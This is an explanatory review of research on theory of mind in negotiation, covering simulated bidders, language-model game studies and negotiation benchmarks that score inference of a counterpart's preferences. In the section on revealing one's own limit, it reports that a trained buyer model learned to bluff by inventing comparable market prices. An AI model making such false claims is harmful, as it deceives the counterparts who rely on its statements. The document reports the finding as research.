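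An example from the paper shows how each order changes the bid. A first-order bidder expects its rival to make one of two offers with equal probability, one that the responder will refuse and one that is worth 55 points to her. If the bidder also offers her 55, it keeps 75. She picks at random between tied offers, so the bidder would lose a quarter of the time, and the bid has an expected value of 0.75 × 75 = 56.25. If it offers her 60, it keeps only 70 but is certain to win, so it offers 60.

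A second-order bidder expects a first-order rival to reason like this and offer 60. In the paper's example, matching that offer gives the second-order bidder a 50% chance of keeping 65, for an expected value of 32.5. To outbid the rival, it would have to give up a chip it needs, leaving it with a gain of only 5, so it matches the offer.

Each run consisted of 1,000 practice games and one that counted, and the researchers averaged the results of 5,000 runs. They varied how much changed from one game to the next. When nothing changed, a zero-order bidder gained about 15 points against a zero-order rival, compared with 16.8 for a first-order bidder. When the goals changed in every game, the zero-order bidder gained very little, and the advantage of first-order reasoning grew. When the board and chips changed too, the zero-order bidder gained nothing, while the first-order bidder gained 22.0.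 Second-order and third-order reasoning brought smaller additional gains in all three settings, at least against rivals that used theory of mind, and fourth-order reasoning brought none.

Much of the extra value went to the responder, who used no theory of mind. When nothing changed between games, the responder gained 21.4 points with two zero-order bidders, who gained about 15 each. With two second-order bidders, the responder gained 28.1 and the bidders gained 14.4 each. Each bidder reasoned more deeply to beat the other, and this competition raised what they had to offer the responder. Third-order reasoning helped only the bidder who used it.

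De Weerd and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is most useful when experience is a poor guide. Unlike an agent that only remembers which offers succeeded, an agent that understands why people accept offers can apply that knowledge to a board it has never seen. They think this at least partly explains why first-order reasoning had helped so little in the earlier study. Players who exchange several offers on one board have time to learn what the other player will accept, even without thinking about their goals.

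The zero-order agent also changed between the two studies, which probably matters. In the earlier study, it grouped offers by the number of chips, so it could apply what it had learned to any board, and it made good deals even though every game used a new one. In the later study, it kept separate records for every combination of board, chips and the responder's goal. With more than 10¹⁷ possible boards, those records were useless when the board changed, and the agent ended up asking for all the chips every time. The 22-point gain therefore shows the advantage of first-order reasoning over an agent that can't generalize, and it would presumably have been smaller against a zero-order agent that could.

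*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes higher-order reasoning as especially useful in negotiations that are unpredictable or involve incomplete information. De Weerd and colleagues simulated both settings, but in the one with hidden preferences, second-order reasoning helped only against counterparts that also used theory of mind.

### How deeply language models reason

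De Weerd and colleagues programmed the order of reasoning into their agents. With a language model, researchers have to infer it from the model's choices, as they do with people. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with two repeated games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Both games reward a player for working out how the other side reasons, though neither is a negotiation.

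In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while a computer-controlled employer chooses whether to inspect. Working pays off if the employer inspects, and shirking pays off if it doesn't. The employer tracks the employee's habits and accounts for what the employee has learned about the employer's habits. Some models only chose a move, while others had to predict the employer's move before choosing. The table shows the average payoff per round.

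| Player | Simply chose | Predicted first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested |

GPT-5 and the version of GPT-4.1 that predicted first did about as well as people, and the others did worse. Predicting first helped all three models that tried it, although only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were at chance level and Gemini's were below it, so these two models may have gained simply by becoming less predictable. Without the instruction to predict, DeepSeek worked in only 1 per cent of rounds, which made it easy to exploit for an employer that tracks habits. With the instruction, it worked in 40 per cent.

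In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, players faced three programs for 40 rounds each. The simplest based its moves on its own past choices, the next predicted the player's move, and the most sophisticated predicted how the player would predict the program's move. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, and DeepSeek did much worse. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three and did best against the most sophisticated one.

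Sohail and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate, from the choices alone, how deeply each player thought the program was reasoning. The best response is to reason exactly one step deeper than the program, since a player who goes further is responding to moves the program won't make. GPT-5 matched this pattern against all three programs, while people clearly matched it only against the simplest.

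The evidence that GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning is weaker than the evidence that it won. The estimate left out the 45 per cent of rounds in which players had no clear belief about the program. A different model of layered reasoning fit GPT-5's choices better once the comparison penalized complexity. Players who adjusted correctly more often did not earn significantly more.

The comparison with people was also uneven. The language models saw a record of the last ten rounds before every choice and had no time limit, whereas people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would strengthen the comparison. They collected the models' choices between August and October 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

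The larger gap is between rock-paper-scissors and negotiation. In rock-paper-scissors, the players already know each other's preferences, and one can win only if the other loses, so GPT-5 had no hidden priorities to discover and no joint value to create. The simulated first-order agents in Colored Trails are a reason for caution about applying the result to negotiation, because an ability that would have helped them win a purely competitive game gave their counterpart the larger share of the deal.

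## How accurately language models read a counterpart

Negotiation is a good test of theory of mind because an experimenter can fix the hidden preferences in advance. Each side gets a private table of points, so a guess about what the counterpart wants most is either right or wrong. The tables also determine what every possible deal is worth to each side. If there are a few thousand possible deals or fewer, a computer can list them all, find the Pareto frontier and calculate how much joint value an agreement leaves unclaimed. In many other tests, a model answers questions about what a character in a short story believes or wants. Those questions also have right answers, but the model's replies don't affect what happens in the story.

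### Following a conversation

An early test, *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), used 395 dialogues in which two people played campsite neighbours and divided packages of food, water and firewood. After each round, a language model had to answer two questions: which item each person wanted most, second most and least, and what each thought the other wanted. Of the six models tested (GPT-4, ChatGPT, two versions of Claude and two of Llama 2), GPT-4 did best. It got the whole order right 63 per cent of the time on the first question and 58 per cent on the second, compared with 91 per cent for people. Its score depended heavily on the format of the question, and was only 20 per cent on the first question when it had to choose a complete ranking instead of filling in the three places.

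Graduate students supplied the answers counted as correct, based on what each conversation had suggested so far. In the paper's example, a camper says they really need food, and the students label food as the camper's favourite item. In the next round, the camper settles for one package of food and asks for three of firewood, and the label changes to firewood. But participants were assigned fixed preferences before the talks began, so at least one label must be wrong about what the camper wanted. The scores therefore measure how well a model follows a conversation, not whether it can recover information a speaker withholds.

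### Estimating preferences from offers alone

*Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' estimates of a negotiator's preferences with the true preferences. Four negotiating programs played one another in five settings with between 240 and 625 possible deals. In each of the 60 negotiations, a language model saw one side's offers and the time left at each offer, then estimated that side's weight for every issue and score for every possible result.

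The researchers used these estimates to rank all possible deals by their value to that side, then measured the correlation between this ranking and the true one. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers tested eight language models and two frequency models, which rely on counting. The table shows five of the language models and both frequency models, with averages calculated from the published figures.

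| Estimator | Car | Fruit | Energy | Holiday | Island | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist (counting) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Scientist (counting) | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
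| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The other three were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally outperform the counting methods. The best language model did so in the car and holiday settings, and tied with the better counting method in two others. But someone choosing an estimator can't know in advance which will do best, and on average the simpler of the two counting methods came first. It did especially well in the island setting, where the two sides' interests conflicted most.

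Some language models judged how much a deal was worth to the counterpart more accurately than the simpler counting method did. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error averaged 0.17 across the five settings, compared with 0.24 for the counting method. This accuracy helps a negotiator more in claiming value than in finding a trade.

The test was fairly easy for two reasons. The prompt included the rules that frequency models rely on, namely that early offers reflect a party's ideals and that an issue matters less if it changes often, so the models only had to apply them. The counterparts were also programs that conceded in fairly regular ways and did not try to mislead.

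### Good conversations, poor deals

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, scored both the inferences and the deals. They generated 40 scenarios, framed as job offers or supplier contracts. Each scenario had five issues with five possible results per issue, which made 3,125 possible deals. Two issues allowed a trade, the parties had opposed interests on one, they wanted the same result on another, and the last hardly mattered to either side. Neither party was supposed to accept less than 30 per cent of its best possible score.

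Agents from two model families negotiated each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. They played each side twice, once instructed to describe their priorities truthfully and once allowed to misrepresent them. The paper does not name the two families or the model that later read the transcripts.

The agents reached agreement in 96.2 per cent of negotiations, after about six turns on average. Li and colleagues judged the quality of these deals by comparing them with the average of all the deals both sides would have accepted.

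| Measure | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| Joint value left unclaimed | 20.5 per cent | 24.1 per cent |
| Best result missed on the compatible issue | 76.6 per cent | 75.2 per cent |

Only one of the 154 agreements was on the frontier. The agents created slightly more joint value than random choice would have, but they were no better than random choice at finding the result both sides wanted on the compatible issue, where anything other than the best of the five results counts as a miss. Thompson and Hastie found that human negotiators also overlook compatible issues. Permission to mislead doesn't explain the poor deals, since agents left 19.5 per cent of joint value unclaimed when told to be honest and 21.6 per cent when allowed to mislead, a difference that may be due to chance.

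Li and colleagues then had a single language model read the fixed transcripts from both sides, in nine versions of the task, totalling 2,880 probes. In the basic version, the model took the role of one negotiator, saw that negotiator's points and estimated the counterpart's preferences. It correctly named the counterpart's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess among five issues. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents given only the conversation also did better than chance.

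The reader recognised the compatible issue in only 37 per cent of cases. Its estimate of the counterpart's reservation value was off by an average of 23 points out of 100, which would make a final offer close to the counterpart's limit very risky. Its confidence averaged 0.54 when it had the top priority right and 0.52 when it didn't, so an agent couldn't use it to decide whether to ask another question. *GENEGO* could use its bootstrap to make that decision.

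### The projection test

One reason for these errors is *projection*, or assuming that others want what one wants oneself. To test for it, Li and colleagues had to change the reader's own preferences without changing the evidence about the counterpart. They couldn't simply give the bicycle shop's owner new points after the negotiation, because her offers would no longer make sense. They used an outsider instead. With the shop owner and her supplier as the example, the test works like this:

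1. An outsider who has a private table of points for the same issues reads the finished transcript.
2. In one version, the outsider's points match the supplier's, so payment matters most to both.
3. In the other version, the outsider's points run the opposite way, and every word and offer in the transcript stays the same.
4. In both versions, the outsider has to say what matters most to the supplier.

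In the experiment, the reader was right 66.6 per cent of the time when its own points matched the counterpart's and 51.6 per cent of the time when they were opposed. The transcript was the same in both cases, so a reader who relied only on it would have given the same answers. At least 15 per cent of the reader's answers must therefore have changed between the two cases. The gap in accuracy was between 14 and 18 percentage points whichever model family played the counterpart and whichever side it took.

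*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how agents reason about other minds, uses an explanation from research on people. When people take another's perspective, they start from their own and don't adjust far enough. A model that happens to share a supplier's priorities needs no adjustment, so it can be right about them without having inferred anything from the supplier's behaviour.

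Other changes had less effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote the counterpart's messages in an assertive tone, the reader identified the top priority correctly 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for an accommodating tone. Describing the counterpart as senior or junior did not change this accuracy, but the senior label raised the reader's estimate of the counterpart's reservation value by about one point.

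An outsider whose points were neither matched nor reversed was right 53.8 per cent of the time. Matching the points raised this by 13 percentage points and reversing them lowered it by only 2, so the 15-point gap doesn't mean that projection lowers a typical negotiator's accuracy by 15 percentage points. In all 40 scenarios the two negotiators had different top priorities, so a negotiator who projected its own would already be wrong in the basic version. Because every reader had points of its own, the experiment can't show how accurate a reader with no stake would be.

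Some projection can be reasonable. If traders in the same business tend to want similar things, a negotiator can use their own preferences as a first guess at a stranger's before the talks, but a full transcript of offers and arguments should outweigh that guess. Li and colleagues suggest having an agent state what it thinks the counterpart wants before it sees its own points, though they have not tested this. They also recommend reporting results separately for parties with similar and opposed preferences, because a test in which most parties want similar things will make models look better at inference than they are.

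### Knowing what the other side thinks

The ninth version tested second-order theory of mind. The model took the role of one negotiator and had to say which issue the counterpart believed mattered most to that negotiator. Its prediction matched the counterpart's recorded belief 72.5 per cent of the time, though that belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time.

A negotiator can correctly predict a counterpart's mistaken belief if both draw on the same conversation. Suppose a shop owner negotiating with a supplier talks mostly about the warranty, although she cares more about delivery. The supplier wrongly concludes that the warranty is her top priority, and she correctly predicts that he thinks so. Both could have reached their answers by noticing which issue she mentioned most. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track what was said much better than the preferences behind it.

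The 72.5 per cent figure probably overstates how well one agent can predict another's beliefs. The same model supplied both the counterpart's belief and the prediction of it, so some of the agreement may only mean that the model interpreted the transcript similarly both times. Two different models might agree less often. Using the same model for both roles doesn't affect the finding that the reader missed the true top priority in nearly half of the cases.

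The reader also seems to have overestimated how much it had revealed. Its answers indicated that counterparts had recognised its true top priority in 68.8 per cent of cases, but they had done so in 51.2 per cent. A negotiating agent that makes this mistake may not explain its priorities clearly enough.

More accurate judgments of a counterpart's preferences went with only slightly better deals. Li and colleagues split the negotiations in half by how accurately the agent had judged those preferences. The more accurate half left 20.0 per cent of joint value unclaimed, compared with 21.3 per cent in the other half. The best result on the compatible issue was reached in 26.7 per cent of deals in the more accurate half and 18.8 per cent in the other. Because Li and colleagues measured accuracy after the negotiation, they can't say whether a better inference would have improved a deal. An agent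 may also infer correctly and then make a poor offer.

### Separating wrong beliefs from wrong moves

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error by replacing the counterpart with a program whose behaviour is fully specified. An agent buys or sells a single item, and the two sides have ten rounds to agree on a price. The program has a hidden reservation value, a degree of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. These features and the course of the talks determine how likely it is to accept, concede or leave. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but does not influence them. Every agent faces the same counterparts, so differences in results come from the agents.

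Thirteen language models each played 1,800 negotiations and estimated the three hidden features during play. The table shows seven of the models, ordered by the error in their estimates. The last column shows the share of the available gain that each model secured for itself when a deal was possible.

| Model | Error in beliefs | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 60 per cent |
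| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 | 69 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 69 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.228 | 61 per cent |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.247 | 52 per cent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 19 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 64 per cent |

The other six were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate beliefs of all thirteen models, yet it got a larger share than Grok 4.20, which had the most accurate. GPT-4o-mini's beliefs were more accurate than Gemini's, but it got less than a third of Gemini's share, partly because it reached agreement in only about half of the negotiations where a deal was possible.

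Bargaining style may explain part of this. According to the TERMS-Bench project site, the program takes advantage of agents that concede quickly and rewards those that hold firm. An agent that habitually holds firm can therefore do well without knowing anything about the particular counterpart.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated negotiations with more information. In one version, the agent received the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden features, given the same offers and messages. In another, it learned the actual features. The researchers also calculated a reference strategy that is close to the best possible against this program. They could then divide the gap between an agent's usual result and the reference strategy into three parts:

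- *Inference* is what the agent gains from receiving the exact probabilities.
- *Uncertainty* is what it gains from learning the actual features as well.
- *Control* is the gap that remains when it knows everything and still plays worse than the reference strategy.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 per cent | 53 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 per cent | 130 per cent | −31 per cent |
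| Grok 4.20 | 18 per cent | 82 per cent | 0 per cent |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6 per cent | 8 per cent | 98 per cent |

The negative figure for control means that Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference strategy once it had full information about the counterpart's features. Zhang and colleagues had calculated that strategy for a simplified version of the game. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even with full information about its counterpart.

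The 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret. The more likely explanation is that the model made little use of a list of probabilities, whereas it could act on a plain statement of the counterpart's limit. It may instead have already inferred nearly everything that the offers and messages revealed, but this is less likely because the beliefs of the stronger models, including this one, did not become more accurate over ten rounds, although each round brought new evidence. If the first explanation is right, the inference figure also depends on how well an agent uses what it is told, so a low figure doesn't prove that its inferences were good.

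All thirteen models got a share 1 to 6 percentage points smaller when the program's messages gave honest clues to its stance than when they gave hardly any. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

*TERMS-Bench* covers only price, so it can't show whether models find trades across issues. Its main measure is how much value a model claims, not how much it creates. All the models except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in more than 90% of the cases where one was possible, so when one of them got a larger share than another, most of the extra came out of the counterpart's share.

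### What newer models may change

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. *TERMS-Bench*, from May 2026, comes closest, while the models tested in *NegotiationToM* are at least three generations behind. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) later tested ten newer models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, on some of the *NegotiationToM* dialogues in five languages. Performance varied with the language, which suggests that the models did not have a firm grasp of what the speakers wanted.

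Newer models do not always score higher on theory of mind tests. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on more than 11,000 questions from nine such tests. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 70.9 per cent, slightly below the 71.6 per cent averaged by a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, though it did better on a test of nested beliefs, with 65 per cent compared with 56. None of the nine tests involved negotiation, and some are old enough that models may have seen the questions in training. *XToM* found signs of this for one of the nine, but not for the negotiation dialogues it also checked.

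Training models to negotiate may change their results more than general progress does. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a model with four billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling task. It scored an average of 0.627 for its principal on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.613 for the much larger GPT-5.2. In a further experiment, models taught to infer the counterpart's preferences, choose a move and then predict the counterpart's next action did better than models taught only which moves to make.

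Of the two theory of mind skills, accuracy in predicting the counterpart's next action was associated with better results, but accuracy in inferring its preferences was not. A model trained in this way could therefore become a better negotiator for its principal without getting much better at working out what the counterpart wants.

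## From a correct reading to a better deal

The simplest way to test whether an agent can use a correct reading of its counterpart is to give it one. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a team at the software company Salesforce did this in a simulated car sale. The language model Qwen3-235B played both buyer and seller, who had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, the car's model and interior, warranty, and the trade-in value of the buyer's old car. For each negotiation, the experimenters randomly set how much each term mattered to each side.

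An informed agent received a list that ranked the counterpart's preferences as critical, important or flexible. It also received advice to exploit the list by treating the counterpart's critical items as leverage, conceding none of them without getting something in return, and offering terms just good enough for the counterpart to accept. The team ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. On the scale below, 0 is a party's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

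| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer | Seller | Joint value | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13 per cent |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12 per cent |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22 per cent |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14 per cent |

When only the seller knew the other side's preferences, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. When only the buyer knew, hardly anything changed. The seller's knowledge clearly helped the buyer, whose gain is more than three standard errors, but it is less certain that it hurt the seller, whose loss is less than two. With DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016.

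The rise in joint value is also uncertain, because the averages cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. The walk-away point was the worst contract within the permitted ranges, so a breakdown left both sides worse off than nearly any deal would have. If failed negotiations count as zero, informing only the seller lowers joint value from about 0.95 to 0.87. However, the breakdown rates are unstable. When the team reran the condition in which neither side was informed for a second experiment, 5 per cent of negotiations failed instead of 13. With DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller did not increase breakdowns.

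### Giving without asking

The informed sellers did pay attention to the list. The team used a language model to extract the agents' beliefs about the counterpart from their private reasoning before each offer. By the middle of the negotiation, about 70 per cent of the informed agents' statements named one of the counterpart's five most important features and the right direction of preference. Their instructions contained the answers, so this shows attention to the list more than skill at inference.

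To see what the agents did with these beliefs, the team calculated two numbers for every new offer. The first measures concession towards the counterpart:

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

The sum covers every feature that the agent mentioned when it reasoned about the counterpart. For each one, d is +1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants more of it and −1 if less, and Δ is the change from the agent's previous offer as a share of the permitted range. The second number measures the agent's own gain on the K features that matter most to it:

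g = (1/K) Σ s × Δ

Here s is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent itself prefers.

Suppose the bicycle supplier's two top priorities are price and payment terms, and he believes that the shop owner wants the frames sooner. He moves the delivery date forward by 30 per cent of its range, which is a concession of 0.3. If he changes nothing else, his own gain is 0. If he also raises the price by 20 per cent of its range in the same offer, his gain is 0.1.

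When agents made a concession, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. It was lowest for whichever side had the extra information. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted. Qwen's buyers held back what they thought the seller wanted, but DeepSeek's buyers were as accommodating as its sellers.

These measures miss some good bargaining. A seller who concedes something now and gets something in return two turns later seems to have given it away. Own gain also falls automatically when an agent concedes on something both sides care about, such as price. Still, the final contracts suggest that sellers did give too much away. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. Their average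 price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way.

All agents had instructions to value agreement and to accept any deal above their walk-away point, which may have made them more generous. But buyers had the same instructions as sellers, so the instructions can't fully explain why sellers conceded more.

### The first price and the trading plan

If agents traded across issues well, the final price would depend on how much each side cared about price. In the 123 negotiations over a saloon car, the final price was only weakly related to either side's weight on price, but strongly related to the first price proposed. A first price could also predict the final price among skilled negotiators if it reflected their priorities, but then the weights would have predicted the final price too.

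The team then tried to make the agents ask for something in return. Before every offer, each agent had to plan a package by naming one feature to concede and another to demand. This did not improve the deals. Informed pairs ended 0.053 from the Pareto frontier without the plan and 0.058 with it, and their breakdown rate rose from 13 to 20 per cent. Given how much that rate varied between identical runs, the rise may be due to chance.

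Two sensible plans can fail together, as they did in one exchange where a buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for $7,000 for the old car. The seller then offered free accessories in return for cutting the old car's value back to $5,000. Both proposed a trade, but each demanded a gain on the old car's value, and neither built on the other's proposal. The team concludes that agents need to plan over several turns.

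When the agents had no plan, telling both sides each other's preferences helped them find more efficient deals, reducing the distance to the frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. The seller gained little from the information.

### Predicting the reply

The trading plan did not require agents to predict the counterpart's response. Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research included that step in a scaffold, a fixed reasoning structure in which the model infers the counterpart's preferences, chooses an action, and then predicts the counterpart's next move.

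They tested the scaffold on a model with four billion parameters in four tasks: dividing objects with a counterpart, dividing camping supplies, haggling over second-hand goods, and negotiating a job contract with five issues. The table shows the agent's own results on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last two columns, the model learned from examples written by GPT-5.2, either with the actions alone or with the full three-step reasoning.

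| Task | Untrained | Scaffold in the prompt | Trained on actions | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| Camping supplies | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Second-hand goods | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job contract | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

Asking the untrained model to follow the scaffold made it worse at every task, especially the job contract. The model did better at every task when trained on the full reasoning than when trained on actions alone. More than half of that advantage came from haggling over second-hand goods, where price is the only issue. In the three tasks that allowed trades, the advantage was between 0.016 and 0.040. Hua and colleagues report only the agent's own results here, so it is unclear whether its counterparts gained or lost.

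The untrained model identified the counterpart's preferences correctly 62 per cent of the time and predicted its next action correctly 54 per cent of the time. Training on the full reasoning raised its accuracy in predicting actions by about 30 percentage points, but raised its accuracy in identifying preferences only to between 63 and 71 per cent. Across the trained versions, only accuracy in predicting actions was associated with better results.

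The experiment shows that a model can name the counterpart's priorities fairly well and still predict poorly what the counterpart will do next. It doesn't prove that preferences are unimportant. Accuracy in identifying them varied so little between versions that it could hardly have explained large differences in results. Predicting how someone will respond to a new package may also depend on some estimate of what they want, even if the model can't state it correctly.

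### Revealing one's own limit

The untrained model also often revealed how much it would pay, so sellers did not need theory of mind to work this out. When buying second-hand goods, it mentioned its target price in 52.7 per cent of its messages. In a separate marketplace task, 62 per cent of its opening messages revealed its budget or the most it could pay, and its first offer averaged 96 per cent of that maximum.

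Training changed this behaviour more than it changed the model's accuracy about preferences. After learning from examples, the buyer of second-hand goods mentioned its target in only 1.0 per cent of messages. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, then lowered the average first offer in the marketplace task to 36 per cent of the buyer's maximum. The two stages of training together raised the buyer's share of the available gain from 17 to 84 per cent.

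In one negotiation over an item listed at $275, the untrained buyer opened at its target of $209 and eventually paid the full $275. The trained buyer opened at $150, moved to $165, rejected an offer of $250 and paid $190. It could have done this without knowing anything about the particular seller.

The trained buyer also learned to bluff. References to market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7 to 29.6 per cent of its messages, although the task gave it no comparable prices. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that it invented some of these references. The habit appeared while the model was imitating examples, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for good prices. A negotiator can therefore score higher by hiding its limit and making false claims, without understanding the other side any better.

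### Trying offers on a simulated counterpart

An agent can also predict replies without any further training, by spending more computation on each offer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, designed a method for agents that negotiate with the same counterpart repeatedly. Before each message, the agent goes through four steps:

1. A language model reads the record of past negotiations, summarizes how the counterpart bargains and takes on its role.
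2. The agent drafts five different strategies and writes an offer for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation after each offer, using the simulated counterpart's replies.
4. It makes the offer that earned it the most in the simulation.

The method adapts *fictitious play*, a procedure from the 1950s in which a player counts an opponent's past actions and chooses the best response to their average. People and programs rarely send exactly the same message twice, so counting doesn't work for conversations, and the method uses a language model to imitate the counterpart instead. When the model's prediction of a reply is uncertain, it is biased towards replies that favour the agent. This encourages the agent to try ambitious offers and learn from the real response.

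Liu and colleagues prove that errors in the simulation add up rather than multiply. If the simulated counterpart's probabilities are off by at most 5 percentage points at each of its four remaining turns, the estimated value of an offer is off by at most 20 per cent of the largest possible reward. The theorem depends only on how well the simulation predicts behaviour, so the agent does not need an explicit estimate of the counterpart's preferences.

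The method was tested in two games. In one, a buyer with a budget of 63 and a seller with costs of 43 bargain over a price. In the other, two parties trade two resources, and each values more the resource that the other values less. Each starts with 25 units of the resource it values at 0.5 points per unit and 5 units of the one it values at 2.5. If each gives the other all of the resource it values less, the worth of each party's holdings rises from 25 points to 75.

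The counterpart was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how much each method changed the agent's score compared with the same model without that method. The two games may use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model and role | Longer reasoning | Rates five offers without simulation | Simulates within one response | Simulates separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
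| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, exchange, moves first | +27.5 | +20.7 | +16.8 | +30.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, exchange, moves second | −0.7 | +1.6 | −11.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Qwen3, exchange, moves first | −7.2 | −0.1 | −4.5 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3, exchange, moves second | +16.9 | +24.7 | +9.2 | +29.7 |

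Separate simulation did best in every row, and in three of four roles with a third model, Llama 3.3. The most important comparison for theory of mind is with an agent that also drafts five offers but rates them without simulating replies. Simulation's advantage over this agent was often small compared with the margin of error. As a seller, Qwen3 gained 18.5 points with simulation and 18.1 without it. As a buyer, it gained 10.0 points with simulation and 4.1 without it. Much of the improvement seems to come from considering several offers before choosing one.

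Longer reasoning left the agent slightly or clearly worse off in half of the rows. When the agent had to draft, simulate and choose in a single response, it sometimes did worse than with no method. Hua and colleagues saw a similar result when they put their scaffold in a prompt. Describing the right steps to a model doesn't ensure that it carries them out well.

In the price game, a better price for the agent comes at the counterpart's expense. In the exchange game, both sides can gain, and their joint value was highest when both used the simulation. The method needs a record of earlier negotiations, so the bicycle shop's owner could use it with a supplier she buys from every spring, but it would be much less useful with a stranger.

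### Asking agents to think, and telling them the answer

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) compared a theory-of-mind prompt with a direct exchange of information. Two agents shared a supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold, and each needed particular combinations for its private projects. Each could send up to five messages before both submitted their purchases at the same time. If they asked for more of any resource than was available, both got nothing. Each game had four rounds.

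The experimenters chose only scenarios that every model in the main tests could solve alone when it saw both sides' projects. Pairs with strongly conflicting goals achieved 18 per cent of the best possible joint reward without talking and 63 per cent with talking, which was still much worse than a single model with full information.

Yao and colleagues then tried two instructions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash as partners. Without either, the pair reached the best joint result in 20.7 per cent of rounds. Telling them to reason about the other party's goals and likely projects lowered this to 16.3 per cent. Telling them to share project details at the start raised it to 28.8 per cent. It also reduced how often the pair asked for too much, from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent of rounds.

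They suggest that the theory-of-mind prompt made the agents deliberate too much, which may be true. But each instruction had only 20 games, or 80 rounds, so the drop to 16.3 per cent could easily be due to chance. Even the difference between the two instructions is slightly less than two standard errors. The safer conclusion is that the prompt did not noticeably help.

In a larger test of 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, both agents could see all the projects from the beginning, so they didn't need to infer anything about them.

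| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible joint reward | 79.6 per cent | 85.3 per cent |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
| Rounds in which the pair asked for too much | 12.3 per cent | 8.1 per cent |
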